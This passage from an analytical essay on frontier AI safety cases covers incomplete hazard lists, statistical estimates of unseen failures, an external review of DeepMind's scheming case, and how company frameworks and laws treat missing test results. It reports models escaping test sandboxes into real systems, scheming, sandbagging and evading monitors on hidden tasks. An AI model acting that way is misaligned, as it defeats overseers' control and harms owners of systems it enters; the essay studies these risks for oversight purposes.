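Every estimate so far has started from a known cell in the grid. Experts can at least discuss how likely a listed hazard such as covert sabotage is, even without a valid test. The invented grid leaves out the hazard of copies of the model at many banks making the same error at once, because nobody has thought of it. That hazard therefore has no scale or threshold, and nobody is estimating it.

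Unlisted hazards also undermine the total. Adding up the limits for each hazard gives an upper limit on the overall risk only if the list is complete:

total risk ≤ sum of the limits for listed hazards + risk from unlisted hazards

A developer who leaves out the last term has in effect set it to zero.

Barnett and Thiergart expect lists of hazards to be incomplete because AI models learn so differently from people. For example, a language model that also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that no human expert has considered. Tests cover even the listed hazards thinly. In informal conversations summarised in Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), developers, testers and governments shared the view that tests could only spot-check each area of risk.

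### How engineers argue that a list is complete

Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, so engineers try to show that their search left few places unexamined. In a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through the design of a plant pipe by pipe. The team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature and pressure, and asks what would happen. A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis, starts from a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. For every command, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or late, or stops it too soon.

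The team records each hazard in a log with its causes, consequences and severity. It can then argue that the log is complete because it asked every question about every part of the diagram. That argument depends on how much the diagram covers. Suppose a model tells a bank when to sell assets. Analysts who diagram only that bank will find the hazard of selling at the wrong moment, but they will miss the hazard of every bank selling at once unless they diagram the whole banking system. A frontier model is harder to diagram than a chemical plant because its users can connect it to almost anything.

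Feakins and colleagues want this work to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. A case written only at release can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and the company claims that this "threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz finds the list useful but objects that good answers to eight dangers the company prepared for are weak evidence about a ninth. They would be stronger evidence if the company had not studied the eight in advance, as with a held-out test set. A developer could test a list's completeness in this way by publishing it with a date and later counting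 how many incidents fell outside it.

### Defeaters and remaining doubt

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in a safety case. If a developer argues that its model is safe because it is safe against six hazards, the possibility of a seventh is a defeater. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. To counter confirmation bias, the developer writes counterclaims and even whole "countercases" for the opposite conclusion, and the finished case records the replies to them. The goal is to leave no credible doubt that could change the case's conclusion.

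The possibility of a seventh hazard never goes away entirely. Assurance 2.0 allows for this, as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains, but someone must accept the unresolved defeaters before the case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts the remaining doubts by their source:

- deductiveness doubt, about whether the smaller claims really imply the larger one
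- evidential doubt, about the quality of the evidence
- interior doubt, about a step that is logically valid but doesn't hold in the actual setting
- contextual doubt, about outside conditions that the developer can't control

An incomplete hazard list mainly creates deductiveness doubt, because a model that is safe against the six listed hazards isn't necessarily safe overall. An unforeseen use creates contextual doubt, which a developer can partly manage by monitoring the model after release.

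One proposed measure of confidence, the Baconian probability, counts how many defeaters (objections to the safety case) a developer has resolved out of all those identified, so nine resolved out of ten is written 9|10. The measure doesn't specify how much each resolved defeater should raise confidence, and it is a poor guide to unlisted hazards. A team that identified three defeaters and resolved them all would report 3|3, which looks better than the 28|30 of a team that searched much harder.

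### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company argued that a scheming model would need both basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini had neither. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to the case, each spending about one day a week on it for three months.

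The reviewers found that the main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was much broader than the argument for it. The evidence concerned only scheming. Google DeepMind had described three threats (sabotage of code, of research and of decisions) but had not argued that these were the only ones. The reviewers' own diagram of the system had 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. The company's tests covered only one of them, the language model itself.

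By studying the whole system, the reviewers found several hazards outside the case's apparent scope:

- a person deliberately misusing a model that is also scheming
- many copies of the model that each have limited access but together could control most of a company's network
- staff who rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems well enough to intervene
- an employee who accidentally gives a model too much access during a test

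The last two require neither stealth nor situational awareness, so they would remain even if every one of Google DeepMind's test results were correct.

The reviewers also looked for counter-examples to the company's premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike crash is a good counter-example, but the Knight Capital error is a weaker one because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they refute the broad claim about severe harm more clearly than the narrower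 claim about scheming.

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, half of which Google DeepMind had already raised, such as the possibility that a model might act too fast for human oversight. The company considered its defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable, and conclude that nobody can accept those risks while the defeaters stand. That standard is right for a decision to release a model but harsh for a research paper, and the reviewers couldn't tell which purpose the case had served.

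The reviewers also declined to put numbers on the strength of the evidence. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Multiplying the results as if they were independent would have greatly exaggerated the evidence. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the behaviours tested, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use.

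More tests of the same kind could not have closed the gap either. The reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. If no trial fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a probability that low would take about three billion trials without a failure.

### Estimating the share of new failures

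Testers can use the failures they have found to estimate how often they will meet a new type. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose testers have observed 200 failures of a model and sorted them into 40 types, 12 of which they saw only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is:

types seen once / failures observed = 12 / 200 = 6%

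This works because we can treat any recorded failure as if it were the next one, seen after the other 199. For 12 of the 200 failures, the type doesn't appear among the others, so the next failure should be of a new type about 6% of the time.

If the testers saw another five types exactly twice, the estimate's standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, giving a 95% interval from roughly 1.5% to 10.5%. If the developer then fixed all 40 known types without creating new ones, about 6% of the original failures would remain.

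The remaining failures could still be the most harmful, because the method counts failures without weighing their harm. A type of failure that accounts for one in 1,000 failures has an 82% chance of not appearing among the first 200.

The method also assumes that testing resembles use, which is doubtful for AI models. Testers mostly look for failures they already have in mind, so they see the same types repeatedly and few types just once, which lowers the estimate. Users bring new tools and tasks, and attackers deliberately look for whatever the testers missed. Suppose a tenth of the failures in real use come from situations that nobody tested. All of those could be new types, so the share of new types could be as high as:

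0.9 × 6% + 10% = 15.4%

The estimate also depends on how the testers sort failures. If they used finer categories and found 30 types of failure that each appeared only once, the estimate would rise from 6% to 15% even though the model had not changed.

A related method estimates how many hazards are missing from a list. Suppose one analyst finds 12 hazards, another independently finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second analyst has found half of the first one's hazards. If that analyst also found about half of all hazards, there are about 20 in total, and since the two have found 16, about four are missing. The DeepMind reviewers each read the case alone before comparing notes, which is the right way to start such a count. But analysts with similar training tend to overlook the same hazards, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

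### Starting from the worst prior

Dominitz and Manski object that Bayesians seldom have a credible basis for their priors, and this objection is especially strong for a poorly understood hazard. In conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, assessors state only beliefs they can defend. They then consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and use the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

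Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a safeguard fails in at most one in 10,000 attempts, and has no other opinion about it. Before any tests, the worst prior assumes that the safeguard always fails in the remaining 10% of cases, so the expected failure rate is about 10%. Now suppose the safeguard survives 1,000 independent attempts. This rules out a safeguard that always fails, and the worst prior changes. It now puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% at about 11 in 10,000. A safeguard with the higher failure rate would still survive 1,000 attempts 32% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the lower rate. The expected failure rate is then:

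(0.9 × 0.905 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.32 × 0.00114) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.32) ≈ 0.00014

| Confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | No tests | 1,000 attempts, no failures | 10,000 attempts, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.4 in 10,000 | 1.04 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.8 in 10,000 | 1.3 in 10,000 |

The result changes greatly over the first 1,000 attempts and very little over the next 9,000. It stays above one in 10,000 however many attempts the safeguard survives, because the assessor never claimed that the rate was likely to be lower.

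The method starts from an assessor's belief about the failure rate and is conservative about everything else. If the assessor can't defend any such belief, the worst prior puts the failure rate close to 100%, and no number of successful tests will lower the estimate. An assessor is in roughly this position with an unlisted hazard, and has no tests for it either.

A long record of safe use could take the place of tests. Engineers sometimes rely on a program's record when they replace it with a corrected version, because they have reason to think the new version is at least as safe. But an AI developer replaces its models every few months with more capable ones, which may be more dangerous, so the old model's good record is weaker evidence about the new one.

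### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026, AI companies discovered that their own tests had created a hazard. OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, this prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests in July. It reviewed 141,006 runs and on July 30 reported three incidents in which its models had entered real systems. It had disclosed a fourth by September 9. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

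Anthropic found these incidents only because another company had reported a problem. Its cybersecurity tests measured how well models could attack, and nobody was checking whether the targets were real. The company admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It concluded that it also needed to set explicit limits in its instructions to the models, verify that sandboxes were sealed, and monitor runs so that they could be stopped in real time.

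The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had considered this kind of hazard in April, three months before Anthropic's disclosure. They described a safety researcher testing a model in a sandbox with unrestricted internet access and a privileged account, and considered it moderately plausible that such a model would steal credentials and establish itself outside the company. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress asks whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. Some hazards missing from one developer's list are already on someone else's, so sharing lists would be an easy way to find them.

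The incident rate should be calculated over the runs in which the model could have reached a real system. Mowshowitz takes these to be all 141,006 runs, which would give a rate of one in 47,000 for the first three incidents, but the letter describes them only as the runs that Anthropic reviewed. If only 1,000 of them had internet access, the rate would be one in 333. Before the review, nobody had noticed the failures, so anyone using the Good-Turing estimate or conservative Bayesian inference would have counted every run as free of break-ins.

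### From "very low" to "low"

After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change, made in the August Risk Report, to increased uncertainty, although it believed that its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". A Claude model's review of the company's assessment, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, said the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company".

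Raising the estimate without rejecting the arguments may look inconsistent, but it can be good reasoning. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in 100,000, there is a 1% chance that the case is badly flawed, and the risk would be one in 100 if it were. The overall risk is:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

The overall risk is about one in 9,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong. If a surprising incident raises that possibility from 1% to 5%, the overall risk rises to about one in 2,000, even if nobody has found a mistake in the argument. The incidents gave Anthropic a reason to make this kind of adjustment, because they showed that it could overlook a serious failure in its own records, and its arguments depend partly on its ability to notice misbehaviour.

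The weakness of Anthropic's estimate is that it states risk in words without numerical limits. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which said "low" where the detailed section said "very low". Readers could not tell from the evidence which was wrong. Mowshowitz also doubts that the company has strict definitions of its risk levels, and would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

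The September card shows how coarse the scale is. On LinuxArena, a test of whether models can complete hidden tasks without being detected, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic left its estimate at "low", partly because it had also strengthened its monitoring. The estimate may be right, but readers can't tell how large an increase would have changed it.

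Numbers would make the judgement easier to criticise, though they wouldn't make it precise. One approach is to divide the risk from unlisted hazards into two factors:

yearly risk ≈ surprises per year × chance that a surprise is catastrophic

A developer can count the incidents of a kind that was not on its list of hazards. If it has four a year and one in 1,000 such incidents would be catastrophic, the yearly risk is about 0.4%. If only one in 100,000 would be, the risk is 0.004%. The developer has to estimate this proportion by judgement, because it cannot work it out from a record of small incidents.

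Very small risk estimates are the hardest to defend. Buhl and colleagues give an example objective of a one in ten million risk per year. If a flaw in the safety case would mean a yearly risk of one in 100, then to meet that objective the developer would have to be at least 99.999% sure that its case had no such flaw, including an overlooked hazard.

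## What company frameworks and laws do when evidence is missing

Company frameworks rarely have a clause about missing results, so the treatment of an untested model usually depends on how the framework words the condition for stronger safeguards. If safeguards apply once tests "demonstrate" a dangerous ability, an untested model doesn't get them, which amounts to the pass rule. If they apply unless the company can rule the ability out, an untested model does get them, which amounts to the fail rule. California and New York now legally require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, so this wording can have legal consequences.

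### "Cannot rule out" decisions

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first release with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level, but it couldn't rule this out.

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It has one test for each skill and regards strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for the High level. GPT-5.3-Codex exceeded all three thresholds, so OpenAI treated it as High even though it remained uncertain whether the model had reached that level.

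Below those thresholds, a model gets the lower classification when there is doubt. If a model exceeded two of them and OpenAI had no result for the third test, the condition, taken literally, would not be met, and the model would keep its lower classification. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that reviews these decisions, also considers other evidence and could still object. But a hazard with no test has no threshold to exceed, so it can't trigger this kind of precaution.

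OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It cites this practice as an example of a safety margin. The framework describes what OpenAI has done but does not promise that the company will do it again, which could matter in court.

Anthropic made a similar decision nine months before OpenAI did. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, which protect a model against theft and misuse for weapons, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force required the company to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. This fail rule was a written commitment, unlike OpenAI's practice.

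Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the new version dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the original had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The company now also publishes Risk Reports with an overall estimate, such as the "low" risk from misaligned models in August 2026. These estimates are closer to the imputation rule.

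### What OpenAI did about Astra

A fail rule has much greater consequences at OpenAI's Critical level, where the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its then-unreleased model Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that some training and evaluation continued under the new controls while a significant number of other tasks waited.

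This fell short of a complete halt, but it didn't necessarily break the framework. The framework lifts the halt once OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, so OpenAI can keep training if it specifies them quickly. The company's announcements give no date for that step.

The precautions were still a significant burden. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The doubt about Astra was not the only reason for the delay, because the company had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

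OpenAI used the time to collect evidence. Experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser, where it found unknown flaws and combined them to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. On a hardened operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

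The first announcement came 25 days before the conclusion, so under a pass rule OpenAI could have run a Critical model without the extra controls during that time. This is one case, and the early results were already alarming, so it doesn't show how often such precautions turn out to be necessary.

The rule also depends on whose doubt counts. In November 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity but only at High for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the model deserved a Critical label for biology but was "not so confident" that it didn't. Someone with that view hasn't ruled out the Critical level. OpenAI evidently had fewer doubts, and under its framework the company decides.

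### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity raised the question of which safeguards it now had to apply. The Preparedness Framework lists several for that level, including safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding its abilities.

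The Midas Project, a watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, alleged within days of the release that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that such a failure could breach SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires large AI companies to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

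OpenAI argued that the safeguards are necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. OpenAI admitted in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

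The framework's text gives some support to OpenAI's reading. A table lists each risk in one column and the "risk-specific" safeguards in the next. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, in the only passage about a model getting around OpenAI's controls. Misalignment safeguards address that risk.

But the safeguards column lists the requirement without any such condition. A separate table requires a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model with long-range autonomy is High or Critical in any category, so the cybersecurity row would add little if it applied only to models with long-range autonomy. The critics' reading is therefore more natural. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

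Even on OpenAI's reading, the defence works only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for this ability. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of multi-step work on a computer's command line, and on the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

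The same system card therefore applied opposite rules to two abilities that OpenAI was unsure about:

| | High cybersecurity capability | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the model had it | Not definitive | None yet, according to OpenAI |
| Tests | Three, each with a threshold | Proxies, with no threshold |
| OpenAI treated the ability as | Present | Absent |
| Rule | Fail | Pass |

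OpenAI could answer that it had estimated the model's autonomy from the proxies, which would be the imputation rule. But it published no estimate or margin, so readers can't tell how close the model came. The card also includes some evidence of autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make meaningful progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. Working for a long time is only part of long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, but these results make it harder to treat the ability as absent by default.

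A later report gives another reason to distrust the proxies. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its existing evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour in an internal model designed to work for very long periods. It warned that evaluations built for models that work for shorter periods may overlook such behaviour. The report is about a different model, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

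If OpenAI had applied the fail rule to autonomy, it would have had to strengthen its protections for GPT-5.3-Codex or use the model less internally. It was already monitoring the model inside the company, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report for internal use.

The complaint has had no known legal result. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Gallagher, writing at least six weeks after the release, mentions no ruling. Gallagher adds that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that in July, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, experts again doubted that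 the company had met the same requirement.

Critics might find the same complaint harder to bring now. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is OpenAI's official framework under California law. Its tables describe capability levels and give examples but have no column of required safeguards like the one in dispute. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and says it includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy.

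### How other provisions treat a gap

The Preparedness Framework has a less visible pass rule in its definition of a hazard. OpenAI sets capability thresholds only for "Tracked Categories", and a risk must be "measurable" to become one. If nobody can build a good test for a severe and plausible risk, the framework makes it a "Research Category". OpenAI studies the risk and lists a "potential response", but the risk has no High or Critical threshold of its own. Research Categories include long-range autonomy and a model's ability to undermine its safeguards or help with nuclear weapons.

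The framework is much more cautious about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI must either find a way to draw out the model's real ability or use a "conservative upper bound" on what it would have scored without sandbagging. The second option applies the imputation rule with a pessimistic estimate.

Other companies' rules vary just as much. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies that developers had published by December 2025. The table classifies some of their provisions, along with several from OpenAI and from Anthropic's earlier policy.

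| Provision | Operative words or duty | Effect on a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all thresholds | "When evaluations demonstrate" a crossing | Pass |
| Meta, critical threshold | "is assessed to have reached" it | Pass |
| Magic, before releasing frontier coding models | Develop dangerous-capability tests first | Fail, until a test exists |
| Anthropic, policy in force in 2025 | Show that the model is safely below the threshold | Fail |
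| OpenAI, cybersecurity | "cannot rule out" | Fail, after alarming results |
| OpenAI, sandbagging | "conservative upper bound" | Imputation |
| OpenAI, chemical weapons | Biological tests "used as indicators" | Imputation |
| OpenAI, risks it can't measure | Must be "measurable" to have a threshold | Pass |

Under Amazon's wording, a developer that skips a test has no result that could "demonstrate" a threshold crossing, so it has to apply fewer safeguards if it tests less. Amazon may well be more cautious in practice than its wording requires. Magic's commitment avoids the problem in Amazon's wording because Magic can't release the model until it has developed the test.

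None of these rules applies to a hazard that a policy leaves out. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's policies covered manipulation, and Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

Companies also decide whether their own rules apply to a model. Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson first replied that the existing evaluations for Gemini 3 Pro applied. Google later added that it had run more safety evaluations.

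Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model. If so, the earlier results came from a different checkpoint. Google's later answer may mean that it had the new results and only outsiders lacked them, but outsiders had no way to check.

xAI's case involved a known result. In August 2025, the company published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. By declaring the test irrelevant, it turned a bad result into a gap and then applied the pass rule. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts as an agent.

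OpenAI has since proposed a stricter approach to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This rule would treat the absence of an entire safety argument as a failure, so the run could not continue. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

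### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the binding EU AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks for their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A developer can't leave out one of these risks on the grounds that it is difficult to test.

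For each risk, signatories must also define "measurable" tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory therefore has to show which tier its model is in, which is hard to do without evidence. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that tests missed some of the model's abilities. It must explain that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office. For the four named risks, these requirements come close to treating missing evidence as a fail.

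OpenAI's treatment of manipulation fits these requirements poorly. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation as one of its four risks but defines no tiers for it. According to the framework, such risks may be best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release, "rather than model evaluations before deployment". If so, a missing manipulation result would not delay a release. Monitoring can catch a campaign already under way, but it can't supply the evidence the Code requires before release. The published document only summarizes what OpenAI has prepared for the EU, so the full version may contain tiers.

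The framework handles nuclear weapons differently. OpenAI says it can't fully study this risk outside a classified setting, but argues that the risk is limited by physical obstacles such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Using outside information in place of a complete test is a form of the imputation rule. The argument would be stronger with a figure for the remaining risk.

The Code sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The developer must know the reference model well and foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known changes, for example in its architecture or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk. A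 model that qualifies doesn't need the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise calls for.

This imputation rule has stated conditions, which makes it stricter than calling a checkpoint "representative". The developer still has to run some tests on the new model, and a higher score can rule out using another model's results for it. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about seven points higher than GPT-5.5 on biochemistry knowledge, so if that test counted as a relevant benchmark, GPT-5.5's results probably couldn't be used for Pro. The conditions work less well for dangers that the benchmarks don't measure, such as deception.

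A company that breaks the Code doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses an easy way to show that it complies. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 leaves most of these choices to the developer. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches, among other things, "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or specify whether a missing result should count for or against a model. It makes a fail rule enforceable if the framework contains one, but it also lets a developer whose framework contains a pass rule comply by applying that rule.

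When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and of their results. It doesn't have to list the assessments it decided against, so a reader may learn that a model did well on biology but not that nobody tested it for manipulation. The law is stricter about redactions than about tests that were never run. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

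SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reported a test it never ran would clearly risk violating this rule. It is less clear whether a developer would violate it by calling a model safe without mentioning an untested hazard, and the answer might depend on how broad the claim was.

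The Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Gallagher considers this far too little to deter a company such as OpenAI, which was worth $730 billion at the time. A finding that a company had broken its own safety promises could hurt the company more than the fine, but only if someone investigates.

The law can also fail to cover serious events. When OpenAI's models broke into outside systems in 2026, California's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

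Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws mainly enforce rules that developers write for themselves.

| | Must the developer test a recognised hazard? | Must it disclose or justify a gap? | Main consequence of a breach |
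|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes for the four named risks, with lighter duties for similar models | Must justify its risk judgement to the AI Office | Weaker evidence of compliance with the AI Act, which carries fines |
| SB 53 | Only if its framework requires it | Must explain redactions where possible, but need not list skipped tests | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Mainly as its framework requires | Mainly as its framework requires | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

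These laws can also discourage ambitious promises. A developer that commits to strict rules for missing evidence can be fined for breaking them, which gives it a reason to keep its framework vague. Gallagher therefore wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, as happens in accounting. The policy analyst Dean Ball disagrees. He says AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength. A law requiring developers to list the tests they skipped would avoid much of this disagreement, because lawmakers wouldn't have to decide which tests are best.

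### Federal proposals

These state laws have no federal equivalent, and no bill to regulate frontier AI had become federal law by early December 2026. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, minimum standards or independent checks. If Congress followed this recommendation, developers could lose their state-law duty to follow their own frameworks, and a missing test result would usually have no legal consequence unless another law applied.

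## The arguments for counting a gap as pass, fail or estimated risk

Company frameworks and laws seldom give reasons for how they treat missing results. The reasons matter because an argument that is sound for one kind of gap can be badly wrong for another.

### The case for the pass rule

The argument for counting a gap as a pass runs as follows:

1. People can always think of another hazard, so every model has untested ones.
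2. Most of these hazards are remote.
3. Earlier models had similar gaps and did no serious harm.
4. Holding a model back over every gap would stop all releases and forgo their benefits.
5. Therefore, a gap should count as a pass unless someone has a specific reason for concern.

The list of possible hazards is almost certainly endless, but even if each hazard is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does may not be small. If each of 1,000 hazards has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe this year, the total chance is at most one in 1,000. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance, the total could be as high as 10%. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell these two cases apart.

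The good record of earlier, less capable models is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 50 comparable models were each used for a year without a catastrophe, the yearly chance of a catastrophe per model could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 3% would take about 100 such models.

The argument that the fail rule would stop all releases is the most convincing, but it only counts against applying the rule to every conceivable hazard. It doesn't excuse a developer that has a test for chemical weapons, a single well-known hazard, and chooses not to run it.

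Opponents of cautious regulation also object to assuming the worst. A speech published by the Cato Institute argues that pessimistic estimates of cancer risk can never be proved wrong, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates carcinogens using an upper confidence limit, and the true risk could be zero and still lie within the limits. This isn't a flaw in the estimate, since an upper limit isn't meant as a prediction. But a regulator that restricts a harmless AI model may never find out that it was harmless, and so may not learn from the mistake.

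### The case for the fail rule

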